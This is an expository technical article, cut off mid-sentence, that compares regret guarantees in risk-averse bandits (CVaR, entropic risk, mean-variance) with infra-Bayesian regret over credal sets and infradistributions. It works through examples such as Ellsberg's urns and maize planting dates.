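# Regret in risk-averse bandits and reinforcement learning, compared with infra-Bayesian regret

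## Regret, risk functionals and sets of distributions

Regret is the usual measure of performance in the theory of learning by trial and error. It is the total by which a learner falls short of a comparator, which is a policy, or the best of a class of policies, chosen with knowledge of the environment. Most of the theory scores both the learner and the comparator by their average reward. Research on risk-averse bandits and reinforcement learning replaces the average with a risk functional, a number that also reflects how bad the bad outcomes are. Infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning that Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel have developed since 2020, keeps the average but allows a hypothesis to leave part of the environment unspecified. It scores the learner by the average reward the learner would earn if the unspecified part turned out as badly as the hypothesis allows.

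A risk-averse learner can have a good probability estimate for every outcome and still dislike the spread of outcomes, whereas an infra-Bayesian learner lacks some of the probabilities. In *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, Kosoy and Pathak (2026) point out that a learner can model its environment exactly only if the learner is more expressive than the environment, which is not the case when the environment contains other agents of similar complexity. The formulas for the two still look alike, because many risk functionals can be written as worst-case expectations over a set of probability distributions. Whether the regret guarantees also agree depends largely on who produces the data the learner learns from.

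### Bandits, episodes and ordinary regret

The simplest setting is the multi-armed bandit, which takes its name from slot machines. On each of T rounds a learner picks one of K actions, or arms, and receives a random reward. Each arm has its own reward distribution, which stays the same from round to round and which the learner does not know. If μ* is the largest mean reward among the arms, the regret after T rounds is

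R_T = T·μ* − E[r₁ + … + r_T].

The comparator pulls the best arm every time. The learner first has to find out which arm that is, and every pull of a worse arm adds the difference in means to its regret.

The master's thesis *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) collects the standard results for K arms, T rounds and rewards between −1 and 1. The classical algorithm, UCB ("upper confidence bound"), pulls the arm with the highest sum of average reward and a bonus of 2√(ln T / n), where n is the number of times that arm has been pulled. An arm with few pulls has a large bonus, so the learner tries it again; if its rewards are low, the extra pulls shrink the bonus and the learner switches to other arms. The regret of UCB is at most 8√(K·T·ln T) + 3K for any set of arms. Little improvement is possible, since for every learner and every T there are arms on which the regret is at least √(KT)/10.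 At this √T rate, a hundred times as many rounds bring ten times the regret, so the regret per round falls to a tenth.

The other common rate is logarithmic. If the best arm beats the next best by a gap g, the regret of UCB is also at most 16K·ln T / g + 3K, and ln T only doubles between a thousand rounds and a million. This is compatible with the lower bound because the logarithmic bound keeps the arms fixed as T grows, while in the lower bound the arms may depend on T and get harder to tell apart. Telling apart two arms whose means differ by g takes roughly 1/g² pulls, and each pull of the worse arm adds g to the regret, so the total is about 1/g. The regret is largest when g is near 1/√T, a difference that T rounds can barely detect, and there it is about √T. With two arms and a gap of 0.1, the logarithmic bound drops below the other upper bound only after about 7,100 rounds.

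A Markov decision process (MDP) adds a state to the bandit. The learner's action now yields a reward and also determines, through fixed but unknown transition probabilities, the next state, so that a good action may be one that pays nothing now and leads somewhere better. In the episodic version the process stops after H steps and starts again from an initial state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. If V(π) is the expected total reward of policy π in one episode, V* the largest such value, and π_m the learner's policy in episode m, then the regret after M episodes is

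R_M = (V* − V(π₁)) + … + (V* − V(π_M)).

The usual rate is √M, multiplied by factors that depend on H and on the numbers of states and actions.

The Markov assumption is less restrictive than it seems. *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism*, a tutorial that uses losses instead of rewards, shows that any environment with finitely many actions and observations is an MDP if its states are whole histories. Assuming that the environment restarts after each episode is more restrictive, because it limits the harm from a mistake to one episode. The tutorial does not assume restarts and considers a single unending interaction, which is arguably more realistic for an agent in an open world.

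### Three ways to score a risky reward

A reward X that is 1 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise has mean 0.9 and variance 0.09. A risk functional turns such a distribution into one number, which we can read as the sure reward the decision-maker would accept instead.

Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, at level α is the mean of the worst α fraction of outcomes. For α = 0.2, the worst fifth of the outcomes of X consists of the zeros, which have probability 0.1, and an equal share of ones, so the CVaR is 0.5. At α = 1 it is the ordinary mean. At α = 0.1 or below, only zeros remain and the value is 0. An equivalent formula is

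CVaR_α(X) = max over b of { b − E[max(b − X, 0)] / α },

and here b = 1 attains the maximum: 1 − 0.1/0.2 = 0.5. The second form is handy for learning because the expectation in it is an ordinary one, which a learner can estimate from samples.

Entropic risk with parameter β > 0 is −(1/β)·ln E[exp(−βX)]. The exponential gives low rewards extra weight, and the logarithm converts the result back into units of reward. If X is 1 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise, the value is −ln(0.9·e⁻¹ + 0.1) ≈ 0.841 for β = 1 and about 0.449 for β = 5. Entropic risk approaches the mean as β approaches zero and the worst outcome as β grows. For small β it is close to the mean minus β/2 times the variance.

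Mean-variance scoring defines the value of X as E[X] − θ·Var(X), for some θ > 0. With θ = 1, the value is 0.81. With θ = 11, however, it is 0.9 − 0.99 = −0.09, so a decision-maker who uses this score prefers a sure reward of 0 to X, even though X is never below 0 and usually equals 1.

### Risk as a worst case

That oddity is a failure of monotonicity. A functional is monotone if a reward that is at least as high as another in every outcome always gets at least as high a value. It is cash-additive if adding a sure amount to the reward raises the value by exactly that amount. It is concave if the value of any weighted average of two rewards is at least the same weighted average of their values, so diversifying does no harm. A functional with all three properties is called a convex risk measure, because finance counts losses instead of rewards, which flips the sign and turns concave into convex.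 A convex risk measure is coherent if multiplying the reward by a positive constant also multiplies the value by that constant. CVaR is coherent. Entropic risk is convex but not coherent, and mean-variance is neither because it is not monotone.

On a finite set of outcomes, a functional ρ is a convex risk measure exactly when one can write it as

ρ(X) = min over Q of { E_Q[X] + c(Q) },

where Q ranges over all probability distributions on the outcomes and c(Q) is a penalty, possibly infinite. (With infinitely many outcomes the theorem needs a continuity condition.) One can read the formula as a move by an opponent, whom the literature likes to call nature. Nature replaces the actual distribution P with some Q that is bad for the decision-maker, and c(Q) is the amount that the decision-maker gets back when nature does so. In a coherent risk measure the penalty only takes the values zero and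 infinity. To see why, note that the smallest penalty that works for Q is the largest possible value of ρ(X) − E_Q[X] over all rewards X. If ρ scales with the stakes, multiplying X by ten multiplies this difference by ten, so its largest value is either zero or unbounded. Nature then has a list of distributions that it may use freely and can use no others.

For CVaR the list is short to describe:

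CVaR_α(X) = min { E_Q[X] : Q has density at most 1/α relative to P }.

No outcome may become more than 1/α times as likely as it is under P. With α = 0.2 the factor is five, so nature can raise the probability of a zero reward from 0.1 to 0.5. The expected reward then drops to 0.5, as before.

For entropic risk nature may pick any Q that gives no probability to outcomes P excludes, but it pays for the distance:

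−(1/β)·ln E[exp(−βX)] = min over Q of { E_Q[X] + KL(Q‖P)/β }.

Here KL(Q‖P) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average under Q of the log of the ratio of Q's probability to P's. It is zero when Q equals P and grows as they differ more. The minimizing Q multiplies each outcome's probability by exp(−βx), then rescales so the probabilities sum to 1. For X and β = 1, this raises the probability of zero reward from 0.1 to 0.232. The expected reward under Q is 0.768 and the penalty is 0.073, so their sum is 0.841.

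Doubling the stakes separates the functionals.

| Functional | Value of X | Value of 2X |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| CVaR, α = 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Entropic risk, β = 1 | 0.841 | 1.506 |
| Mean-variance, θ = 1 | 0.81 | 1.44 |

Doubling X doubles the minimum of E_Q[X] over a fixed set of distributions Q. It does not generally double the entropic value, so no such set can reproduce that value without penalties.

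Mean-variance also has a dual form, with penalty E_P[(q − 1)²]/(4θ), where q is the density of Q relative to P. But the minimum is taken over weightings Q that can be negative, as well as over probability distributions. For X and θ = 1, the minimizer is a probability distribution, which assigns probability 0.28 to the outcome 0. When θ exceeds 5, the minimizer gives the good outcome negative weight, so it can no longer be interpreted as a distribution chosen by nature.

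### Credal sets and infradistributions

Infra-Bayesianism starts with a credal set, which is a closed convex set of probability distributions, and scores a reward by its lowest expected value over the set. Kosoy motivates this with two urns described by the economist Daniel Ellsberg. Urn I holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and urn II holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportion. A bet pays $100 if a ball of the named color is drawn. People usually value the red and black bets equally within each urn, but value both bets on urn II less than those on urn I. No single probability of red in urn II explains this, because if that probability is q, the two bets are worth 100q and 100(1 − q) dollars, which add up to $100, just as in urn I. With a credal set in which the probability of red in urn II runs from 0.4 to 0.6, each bet on urn II is worth $40, while each bet on urn I is still worth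 $50. Requiring the set to be closed and convex does not change any score, since adding mixtures and limit points to a set never lowers the minimum.

This is the mathematics of a zero-sum game, but as Kosoy stresses, the opponent need not exist. It is a device for expressing aversion to uncertainty that one cannot quantify. The order of moves in the imaginary game still matters. Someone who tosses a fair coin to decide which color to bet on in urn II has an even chance of winning whatever the urn contains, so the randomized bet is worth $50 if nature must settle the contents before the toss, but $40 again if nature moves after it. In the bandits that Kosoy and Pathak study, nature moves after the learner has picked an arm, so randomizing gains nothing unless mixtures of arms are themselves arms.

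CVaR has exactly this form. Kosoy and Pathak observe, in discussing related work, that the distributions with density at most 1/σ relative to a fixed base distribution form a credal set. Online learning theorists call an opponent restricted to these distributions a smoothed adversary. With σ = α and P as the base distribution, this credal set is the one in the dual formula for CVaR.

Covering penalties requires a larger class of objects. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) describe an infradistribution, for finite problems, as a set of pairs (λμ, b), where μ is a probability distribution, λ ≥ 0 is a weight that scales μ into a measure, and b ≥ 0 is a constant. Each pair gives a reward f the score λ·E_μ[f] + b, and the infradistribution gives f the lowest score among its pairs. They normalize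 so that a certain reward of 0 scores 0 and a certain reward of 1 scores 1. An infradistribution is crisp if the pairs that matter for the minimum all have λ = 1 and b = 0, which makes it a credal set, and non-crisp otherwise. CVaR is therefore crisp. Entropic risk is the non-crisp infradistribution with pairs (Q, KL(Q‖P)/β), where λ = 1 for every Q and the penalty is the constant b.

The weights and constants accommodate functionals from finance, but they also appear as soon as an agent with a crisp hypothesis learns something. Suppose the hypothesis contains two distributions. Under the first, a signal is certain to come, and a gamble then pays 1 with probability 0.9. Under the second, the signal comes with probability 0.3, and the gamble then pays nothing. Without the signal, the agent receives 1 whatever it chose. If the signal comes, conditioning each distribution separately and taking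 the worse one values the gamble at 0. The update rule that Aryal and colleagues implement keeps the second distribution's probability of the signal as a weight of 0.3 and adds the expected reward from the branch without the signal as a constant of 0.7. The gamble's value is then the lower of 0.9 and 0.3·0 + 0.7, which is 0.7, the same as before the signal. An alternative that pays a sure 0.6 after the signal is worth 0.6 both before and after it, so the agent keeps to its plan of taking the gamble. Separate conditioning would make it switch to the alternative.

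*Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism* expresses the same idea with fuzzy sets, in which a distribution can have any degree of membership from 0 to 1. A credal set is the case where every degree is 0 or 1. After the signal in the example, the second distribution has degree 0.3. For rewards between 0 and 1, a distribution Q with degree p has the score p·E_Q[f] + 1 − p. Like the entropic penalty, this reduces Q's influence on the worst case, but here a sure bonus of size a raises Q's score by only p·a. In general, fuzzy hypotheses are therefore not cash-additive and not convex risk measures.

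### Regret when nature has a choice

In the bandit of Kosoy and Pathak, a hypothesis h assigns to each arm x a credal set h(x). The learner knows a class of hypotheses, one of which is true. On each round it picks an arm, nature picks a distribution from the true credal set for that arm, and the learner sees an outcome and collects the reward that goes with it. Nature may choose differently every time and may react to everything that has happened so far. The comparator knows the true hypothesis but not nature's choices, and its target is the best reward per round that it can guarantee. For any hypothesis, crisp or not, infra-Bayesian regret is

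Reg_h(π, T) = max over π′ of V_h(π′, T) − V_h(π, T),

where V_h(π, T) is the lowest score that h gives to the total reward of policy π over T rounds. If every credal set has a single member, nature has nothing to choose and the formula is ordinary regret.

Infra-Bayesian regret uses a less demanding comparator than ordinary regret. Suppose one arm has a mean reward that may lie anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6, a second arm has a mean of exactly 0.45, and nature keeps the first at 0.6 throughout. A learner that always pulls the second arm has no infra-Bayesian regret, since 0.45 is the highest mean reward that anyone could guarantee, but it loses 0.15 per round relative to the best arm in hindsight. Kosoy describes this as a drawback of the framework. In return, the learner needs no assumption about how nature chooses within the sets, and regret of order √T is still possible for some natural classes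 of hypotheses.

A class of hypotheses H is learnable if a single family of policies π_T, one for each horizon, satisfies

Reg_h(π_T, T) / T → 0 as T → ∞, for every h in H.

The policies must not depend on h, though the speed of convergence may. The tutorial mentioned above gives the corresponding definition for ordinary environments, with discounting of future rewards that weakens toward zero instead of a growing horizon. A class fails the definition if the first action can lead to an irrecoverable state and two hypotheses disagree about which action does so, because no policy does well under both.

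Regret for a risk-averse bandit looks similar on paper. In its simplest form it replaces the mean of each arm with its value under ρ:

R_T = T · max over a of ρ(P_a) − E[ρ(P_{a₁}) + … + ρ(P_{a_T})],

where P_a is the reward distribution of arm a and a_t the arm in round t. If ρ is CVaR, the first term equals the infra-Bayesian target for the hypothesis that assigns to each arm the credal set from the dual formula. The resemblance stops at the data. In the risk-averse problem every reward comes from P_a, and the pessimistic distributions exist only inside the formula, so the learner can estimate P_a from a growing sample and compute the CVaR. Under the infra-Bayesian hypothesis nature may really draw from any distribution in the set. With X and α = 0.2, half the rewards may be zeros this week and a tenth of them next week, and no amount of sampling need reveal P.

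### One draw, one episode, one lifetime

The regret formula above applies ρ to each draw and adds up the results. Alternatively, ρ can be applied to the total reward of each episode and the results added, or applied once to the learner's total reward over all episodes. The three totals are equal when ρ is the mean, but not when it is CVaR. For example, suppose the learner receives 1,000 independent draws of X in 100 episodes of ten.

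| CVaR at α = 0.2 of | Value over 1,000 draws |
|---|---|
| each draw, summed | 500 |
| each episode's total, summed | 758 |
| the lifetime total | about 887 |

The mean of the total is 900. The dual formula explains the order. At the first level, nature may make a bad outcome five times as likely in every draw. At the second, a single factor of five applies to the probability of a whole episode, and at the third to that of the entire life, in which good and bad draws mostly even out.

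The choice of level can change which action is best. If an alternative to X pays a sure 0.6 per draw, it is better than X when the functional is applied to each draw, because X is then worth 0.5. When the functional is applied to a whole episode, X is better, because it is worth 7.58 and the alternative is worth 6. A learner with zero regret at the level of draws can therefore have regret that grows linearly with time at the level of episodes. In an MDP, the functional can also be applied in two ways within an episode. A static objective applies it once, to the episode's total reward, while a nested objective applies it at every step, to the current reward plus the value of what follows.

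Entropic risk avoids the problem for independent draws, because the exponential of a sum is a product and the value of the total is therefore the sum of the individual values. With β = 1, for example, 1,000 independent draws of X have a value of about 841 at every level. A learner's rewards are not independent, because the arm it pulls in round 100 depends on what it saw in the first 99. An entropic score of the lifetime total therefore also penalizes the learner for the chance that its own early samples mislead it.

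## The mean-variance bandit

One can also apply a risk functional to the rewards a learner has actually received. Sani, Lazaric and Munos did this with the mean-variance score in *Risk-Aversion in Multi-armed Bandits* (2012), which introduced what they believed was the first bandit problem with risk aversion. One of their motivating examples is a clinical trial, where a treatment that works about equally well for every patient may be preferable to one that works slightly better on average but erratically. As in an ordinary stochastic bandit, each arm has a fixed, unknown reward distribution on the interval from 0 to 1, and nature makes no choices.

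After T rounds, let m be the average of the learner's rewards and s² their variance around m. The learner's score is m − θs², and its regret is

R_T = T · (score of the best arm over T pulls − score of the learner's rewards),

where the best arm is the one with the largest E[X] − θ·Var(X). Sani and colleagues minimize the equivalent loss s² − m/θ and divide the regret by T, which changes the scale but not the problem.

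### Why the losses do not add up

Let θ = 1. Arm 1 always gives a reward of 0.4, and arm 2 has mean 0.5 and variance 0.1, so both score 0.4. A learner that alternates between them has a mean reward of 0.45. The variance of its rewards is the average of the two arms' variances, 0.05, plus 0.0025 because each arm's mean is 0.05 away from 0.45. In the long run its score is therefore 0.45 − 0.0525 = 0.3975, so it loses 0.0025 per round even though it pulls only optimal arms.

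The source of the loss is easier to see if we write the score as a maximum:

E[X] − θ·Var(X) = max over b of E[X − θ(X − b)²].

The best b is the mean. For a fixed b, the right-hand side is an ordinary expected reward, and the losses of different rounds would add up. But the same b must be used for the whole sequence. The best b is 0.4 for arm 1 alone and 0.5 for arm 2 alone, while the alternating learner gets b = 0.45 and loses (0.05)² per round from the mismatch.

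More generally, if a learner pulls one arm k times and the other T − k times, the extra variance costs it a total of

θ · k(1 − k/T) · Γ²,

where Γ is the difference between the means. In the example with 1,000 rounds, one pull of arm 2 costs 0.01, 500 pulls cost 2.5, and 1,000 pulls cost nothing. (Sampling noise changes these totals by at most 0.1.) What a pull of arm 2 in the first round costs thus depends on the 999 decisions after it. The literature often attributes this term to switching between arms, but the number of switches is irrelevant. Pulling arm 1 for 500 rounds and then arm 2 for 500 rounds costs as much as alternating, because the variance of a list does not depend on its order.

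Whether this variance matters depends on the application. Sani and colleagues compare two learners facing an arm that always pays 0 and an arm that always pays 1. One learner alternates between the arms, so its rewards have a variance of 1/4 within every run, but their total is always T/2. The other tosses a coin at the start and stays with the arm it gets, so its rewards have no variance within a run, but their total is either 0 or T. Vakili and Zhao (2016), in *Risk-Averse Multi-Armed Bandit Problems under Mean-Variance Measure*, suggest that variance within the sequence is a suitable risk measure for an investor who dislikes fluctuations over time, while somebody saving for retirement may only care about the final total.

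Zimin, Ibsen-Jensen and Chatterjee (2014), in *Generalized Risk-Aversion in Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits*, considered it undesirable to penalize a learner for switching between equally good arms. They therefore scored each pull by a function of the arm's true mean and variance, and defined regret as the sum of the differences from the best arm's score. Using a method close to UCB, they obtained logarithmic regret for every continuous function. Continuity matters because, if the function jumps at exactly a bad arm's mean and variance, the estimates almost never equal those values, so an optimistic learner keeps returning to the arm.

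### Exploring with a confidence bound, or exploring once

Sani and colleagues' first algorithm, MV-LCB, adapts UCB to the mean-variance score. Stated in terms of rewards, it pulls the arm with the highest empirical score plus a bonus of (1 + 5θ)·√(ln T / k), where k is the number of times that arm has been pulled so far. The 1 allows for error in the estimated mean and the 5θ for error in the estimated variance.

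If an arm's score is lower than the best by a gap Δ, the algorithm pulls it about ln T / Δ² times. In an ordinary bandit each of these pulls adds only Δ to the regret, so a very small gap does little harm. In the mean-variance bandit each pull adds about Δ + θΓ², and the second part does not shrink with Δ, so the total is closer to ln T / Δ² when the gap is small. Two arms with equal scores are the worst case, because the algorithm keeps pulling both. Sani and colleagues show that when variance is the only criterion and two arms give different constant rewards, MV-LCB splits its pulls evenly between them and its regret per round stays at Γ²/4.

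Their second algorithm, ExpExp, avoids this by ending its exploration on schedule. It pulls all arms equally often for a fixed number of rounds, then commits to the arm with the best estimate. The right length follows from a rough calculation. Exploring for τ rounds costs an amount proportional to τ. The estimates are then off by about 1/√τ, so the learner may commit to an arm that is worse by that much and lose T/√τ over the remaining rounds. The two costs are equal when τ is about T^(2/3), which is also the order of the total regret. Sani and colleagues set τ = K(T/14)^(2/3), or about 3,400 rounds for two arms and a million rounds, and prove that the expected regret is at most 2K·T^(2/3) for any arms. (They bound a simplified regret that uses the arms' true means and variances.)

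For each algorithm and horizon, they also searched a grid of two-armed problems for the one with the highest regret, averaged over 500 runs. ExpExp's worst-case regret per round kept falling as the horizon grew, while MV-LCB's leveled off. Their bounds favor MV-LCB on easy problems, where the gap is large.

### The best possible rates

This left open whether any learner could improve on T^(2/3) in the worst case, and whether MV-LCB's regret grows more slowly than √T when the arms stay fixed as T grows. For fixed arms, the simplified regret was at most of order log² T, but converting it back to the actual regret added a term of order √T, so the proof gave only a √T bound.

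Vakili and Zhao answered both questions. With a finer analysis of the confidence-bound algorithm, which they call MV-UCB, they show that its regret is of order log T when there is a unique best arm. They also prove a matching lower bound for families of distributions with one unknown parameter. The constant in front of the logarithm contains Δ + Γ² for each worse arm (their scaling has no θ in front of Γ²), as the regret from a single pull would suggest. In the worst case, they show that regret of order T^(2/3) cannot be improved.

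| Regret after T rounds | Mean | Mean-variance |
|---|---|---|
| Same arms as T grows | log T | log T |
| Hardest arms for each T | √T | T^(2/3) |

Ignoring constants, the worst-case regret after a million rounds is 1,000 for the mean and 10,000 for mean-variance. With 100 times as many rounds, it grows by a factor of 10 for the mean and about 22 for mean-variance.

The proof of the T^(2/3) bound uses two bandits that are hard to tell apart, in which arms are compared only by variance. In both, arm 1 has normally distributed rewards with mean 3/4 and variance 3/16 − 4Δ². Arm 2 gives a reward of 1 with probability 1/4 + 2Δ in the first bandit and 1/4 − 2Δ in the second, and a reward of 0 otherwise. Its variance is therefore Δ higher than arm 1's in the first bandit and Δ lower in the second.

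The learner can find out which bandit it faces only by pulling arm 2 about 1/Δ² times. Since the means differ by about 1/2, each of these pulls adds about 1/4 to the regret if arm 1 is the better arm. A learner that explores enough therefore has regret of about 1/Δ² in that case, and one that doesn't has regret of about TΔ in one of the two bandits. With Δ near T^(−1/3), both amounts are near T^(2/3). In an ordinary bandit, each of these pulls adds only Δ to the regret, so the same balance gives √T. For finite θ, Vakili and Zhao raise the variance of arm 1 to compensate for its higher mean, and the same argument applies.

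So an explore-then-commit method has the right worst-case order, and a confidence-bound method has the right order for fixed arms. Vakili and Zhao show that MV-DSEE, which interleaves scheduled exploration with exploitation, can reach T^(2/3) regret in the worst case and come arbitrarily close to log T on fixed arms, but the two results need different amounts of exploration. They left open whether a single policy could do both without retuning.

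*Thompson Sampling Algorithms for Mean-Variance Bandits* (Zhu and Tan, 2020) replaces the confidence bound with random draws. Thompson sampling keeps a probability distribution over each arm's unknown parameters, draws one set of parameters from it in each round, and pulls the arm that would be best if the draw were correct. Draws for an arm with few pulls vary widely, so the arm gets explored without an explicit bonus. For normally distributed rewards, MTS draws the mean and estimates the variance, VTS draws the variance and estimates the mean, and MVTS draws both. A fourth version handles rewards of 0 or 1.

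The regret is again logarithmic for fixed arms, but the bound for MTS requires the best arm's mean to exceed every other mean by more than θ times the best arm's variance. Near that limit, the constant in front of the logarithm grows without bound. This restriction is plausible for an algorithm that explores only the means, and it is why there are other versions. Zhu and Tan report that their algorithms match the known lower bound for some parameter ranges, and that in simulations they had much lower regret than the confidence-bound algorithms at every level of risk tolerance. The T^(2/3) worst case still applies, as it does to every learner.

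### When a single arm is the right comparator

The regret of Sani and colleagues compares the learner with the best single arm, but Vakili and Zhao show by example that a policy that knows all the distributions can do better than that arm. Suppose there are two rounds, θ = 1, and both arms have normally distributed rewards. Arm 1 has mean 0 and variance 1, and arm 2 has mean 1 and variance 2.1, so arm 1 has the higher score, −1 against −1.1. But if the first pull of arm 1 yields 0.5 or more, a reward from arm 2 is likely to be higher than another reward from arm 1 and not much farther from the first reward. A policy that switches to arm 2 only in that case raises the expected total reward minus squared distances from the sample mean from −1 to about −0.66.

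The optimal policy thus depends on the rewards so far. This is a much more serious complication for the CVaR of an episode's total reward than for mean-variance, where it hardly matters. Vakili and Zhao prove that the optimal policy's total advantage over the best single arm is bounded by a constant when the arms are fixed and the best one is unique, and grows at most logarithmically otherwise. The regret rates are therefore the same for both comparators.

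Cassel, Mannor and Zeevi (2018), in *A General Approach to Multi-Armed Bandits Under Risk Criteria*, asked for which other functionals this is true. They consider any function U of the empirical distribution of rewards, which ignores their order. However the learner chooses arms, after many rounds the empirical distribution is close to a mixture of the arms' distributions, weighted by how often the learner pulled each arm. If U is continuous in the appropriate sense, the best long-run score is therefore the highest value of U on any mixture, and a policy can attain it by choosing arms at random with fixed probabilities. If U is also quasiconvex, meaning that no mixture scores higher than the best of its components, a policy can attain it by always pulling the same arm.

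Mean-variance satisfies this condition because it is a maximum of expectations over b. For each b, a mixture's expectation is the weighted average of its components' expectations, so its maximum over b can't exceed that of the better component. CVaR has the same form, as we saw, and so does entropic risk, which equals the maximum over b of b + (1 − E[exp(−β(X − b))])/β. The Sharpe ratio, which divides the mean reward above some target by the standard deviation, is also quasiconvex. Cassel and colleagues found no established risk criterion that violates the condition.

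This is consistent with the rule that diversification does no harm, because diversification means holding a share of each reward at the same time. If the learner in the first example could take half of each arm's reward in every round, it would get mean 0.45 and variance 0.025, for a score of 0.425. A bandit learner gets only one arm's reward in each round, and choosing each arm in half the rounds gives a score of 0.3975.

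For this class of functionals, Cassel and colleagues adapt UCB by applying U to each arm's empirical distribution and adding a suitable bonus. If one arm is strictly best, the total regret is of order √T up to logarithms, or log T if U is also smooth. The bounds grow with the square of the number of arms, which Cassel and colleagues suspect is an artifact of the proof. *Index-Based Policy for Risk-Averse Multi-Armed Bandit* (2018) also scores the learner's observed sequence, using CVaR and two other risk measures. *A Survey of Risk-Aware Multi-Armed Bandits* (Tan, Prashanth and Jagannathan, 2022) reviews the wider literature.

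Under some objectives outside this class, mixing arms can do better than playing any single arm. In an extreme bandit, the learner's score is its single largest reward. *No Regret Bound for Extreme Bandits* (2015) gives an example where a mixed strategy outperforms every single arm. In a simpler example, one arm always pays 1 and the other pays 10 with probability 0.01 and otherwise nothing. Over 100 rounds, playing only the second arm gives an expected maximum of 6.34. Replacing one of those pulls with the safe arm raises this to 6.67, because the maximum is then at least 1 even if the second arm never pays. The maximum is not a continuous function of the empirical distribution, since changing one reward in a million can change it greatly.

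### Rewards chosen by an adversary

All of these results assume that each arm has a fixed distribution. In the older problem of prediction with expert advice, an adversary may choose the rewards. The learner follows one of several experts in each round and afterwards sees what all of them earned. When the criterion is average reward, some learners have regret per round against the best expert in hindsight that tends to zero on every sequence of rewards. Even-Dar, Kearns and Wortman showed in 2006 that no learner can achieve this when the criterion is mean-variance or the Sharpe ratio. According to Sani and colleagues, it is possible for some simplified measures of risk and return.

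We constructed an example that shows the difficulty. The score is the mean reward minus four times the variance. In the first half of the rounds, expert A gives reward 0 and expert B gives reward 1. In the second half, the adversary makes both experts give 0 or both give 1. If both give 0, A's reward is always 0, so A scores 0, while B scores 0.5 − 4·0.25 = −0.5. If both give 1, B scores 1 and A scores −0.5.

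The learner has to choose in the first half, because its choices in the second half make no difference. Following A gives a regret of 1.5 per round if the ones come, and following B gives a regret of 0.5 per round if the zeros come. However the learner combines A and B, even if it randomizes, its expected regret is at least 0.375 per round for one of the two endings. With average reward as the criterion, it could follow B, because later rewards cannot turn an early gain into a loss. Under the mean-variance criterion, the value of an early 1 depends on the rewards that follow.

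The comparator matters too. Hindsight regret compares the learner with the expert that suits the ending that occurred. Infra-Bayesian regret would instead be based on what a policy can guarantee across both endings. Each expert guarantees only −0.5, and a learner that always follows B matches that.

### A score that prefers nothing to something

Because mean-variance is not monotone, low regret is not always desirable. Let θ = 3, and compare an arm that always pays 0 with an arm that pays 1 or 0 with equal probability. The second arm never pays less than the first, but it scores 0.5 − 3·0.25 = −0.25, while the first scores 0 and is therefore the best arm. A learner with logarithmic regret will find the first arm and collect almost nothing from then on. Sani and colleagues list non-monotonicity among the criticisms of the mean-variance criterion.

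It also rules out an infra-Bayesian reading. The weights in an infradistribution are never negative, so raising a reward in some outcomes cannot lower the reward's score. Any infradistribution must therefore give the fair chance at least as high a score as a sure 0. Mean-variance can score it lower because its dual formula allows negative weights. For the fair chance, the minimizing Q assigns −1 to the good outcome and 2 to the bad one. The expectation is then −1 and the penalty is 0.75, so the score is −0.25.

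Fabio Maccheroni and co-authors proposed a repair in 2009, in work on portfolio choice. They keep the penalty and allow only genuine probability distributions:

ρ(X) = min over probability distributions Q of { E_Q[X] + E_P[(q − 1)²]/(4θ) },

where q is again the density of Q relative to P. For the fair chance, the minimum now occurs when Q puts all its weight on the bad outcome. The expectation is 0 and the penalty is 1/12, so the value is about 0.083, above a sure 0.

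For a fixed b in the maximum, the quantity X − θ(X − b)² rises with X only up to b + 1/(2θ), after which more reward lowers it. The repaired score holds the quantity constant beyond that point, which is equivalent to letting the decision-maker discard any reward that would lower the score. For the fair chance, the best plan is to keep only 1/3 of the winning payment. This gives a mean of 1/6 and a variance of 1/36, so the score is 1/6 − 1/12 = 1/12, as before.

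For rewards between 0 and 1, the two scores are equal whenever θ is at most 1/2, because the minimizing weights are then never negative. They are also equal for the two arms with scores of 0.4, despite the larger θ. The loss from mixing those arms therefore remains after the repair and is not caused by the failure of monotonicity. The repaired score is still a maximum of expectations, so by the argument of Cassel and colleagues, a single arm is still optimal in the long run for bounded rewards. Unlike the original, the repaired score is a convex risk measure, and its pairs (Q, E_P[(q − 1)²]/(4θ)) form a non-crisp infradistribution.

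## The CVaR bandit

CVaR is monotone, so it never prefers a sure 0 to a reward that might be higher and cannot be lower. In the standard CVaR bandit, each arm a has a fixed, unknown reward distribution P_a, and the best arm is the one with the highest value c_a = CVaR_α(P_a). If c* is that highest value and N_a(T) is the number of times the learner pulls arm a in T rounds, the regret is

R_T = sum over a of (c* − c_a) · E[N_a(T)].

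Each pull of a worse arm adds that arm's gap to the regret, whatever the learner does in the other rounds, as in an ordinary bandit.

Choosing a planting date for maize is an example. In *Optimal Thompson Sampling strategies for support-aware CVaR bandits*, Baudry, Gautron and colleagues (2020) used a crop simulator to estimate the yields of four dates on poor, rain-fed soil. The table gives CVaRs and means in kilograms per hectare, based on a million simulated harvests.

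| Planting day | α = 0.05 | α = 0.2 | α = 0.8 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 | 0 | 448 | 2,238 | 3,016 |
| 72 | 46 | 627 | 2,570 | 3,273 |
| 87 | 287 | 1,059 | 3,074 | 3,629 |
| 102 | 538 | 1,515 | 3,120 | 3,586 |

Day 87 has the highest mean, but day 102 has the highest CVaR at all three levels. Baudry and colleagues suggest an α of 0.2 or less for a household that lives on its own harvest, and about 0.8 for a farmer who sells the crop.

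Because CVaR is quasiconvex, no mixture of planting dates beats the best single date. *Preference-centric Bandits* (Tatlı, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025) shows that this holds for every functional that, like CVaR, applies a convex function to the probability of exceeding each reward level. For any strictly concave function, there is a bandit in which a mixture can be better. The paper's example is a measure of spread. If one arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.1 and the other with probability 0.9, and the reward is otherwise 0, choosing between them with equal probability makes 0 and 1 equally likely, which maximizes the spread.

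### Estimating CVaR from samples

The natural estimate of an arm's CVaR is the average of the lowest αn of its n rewards. With 100 rewards and α = 0.05, the average uses only five rewards. With 20 or fewer, the estimate is the lowest reward so far.

Liang (2021), in *Distributionally-Aware Exploration for CVaR Bandits*, a seminar talk on a 2019 paper by Tamkin and co-authors, gives a simple error bound. Let F(x) be the probability that the reward is at most x. For rewards between 0 and 1,

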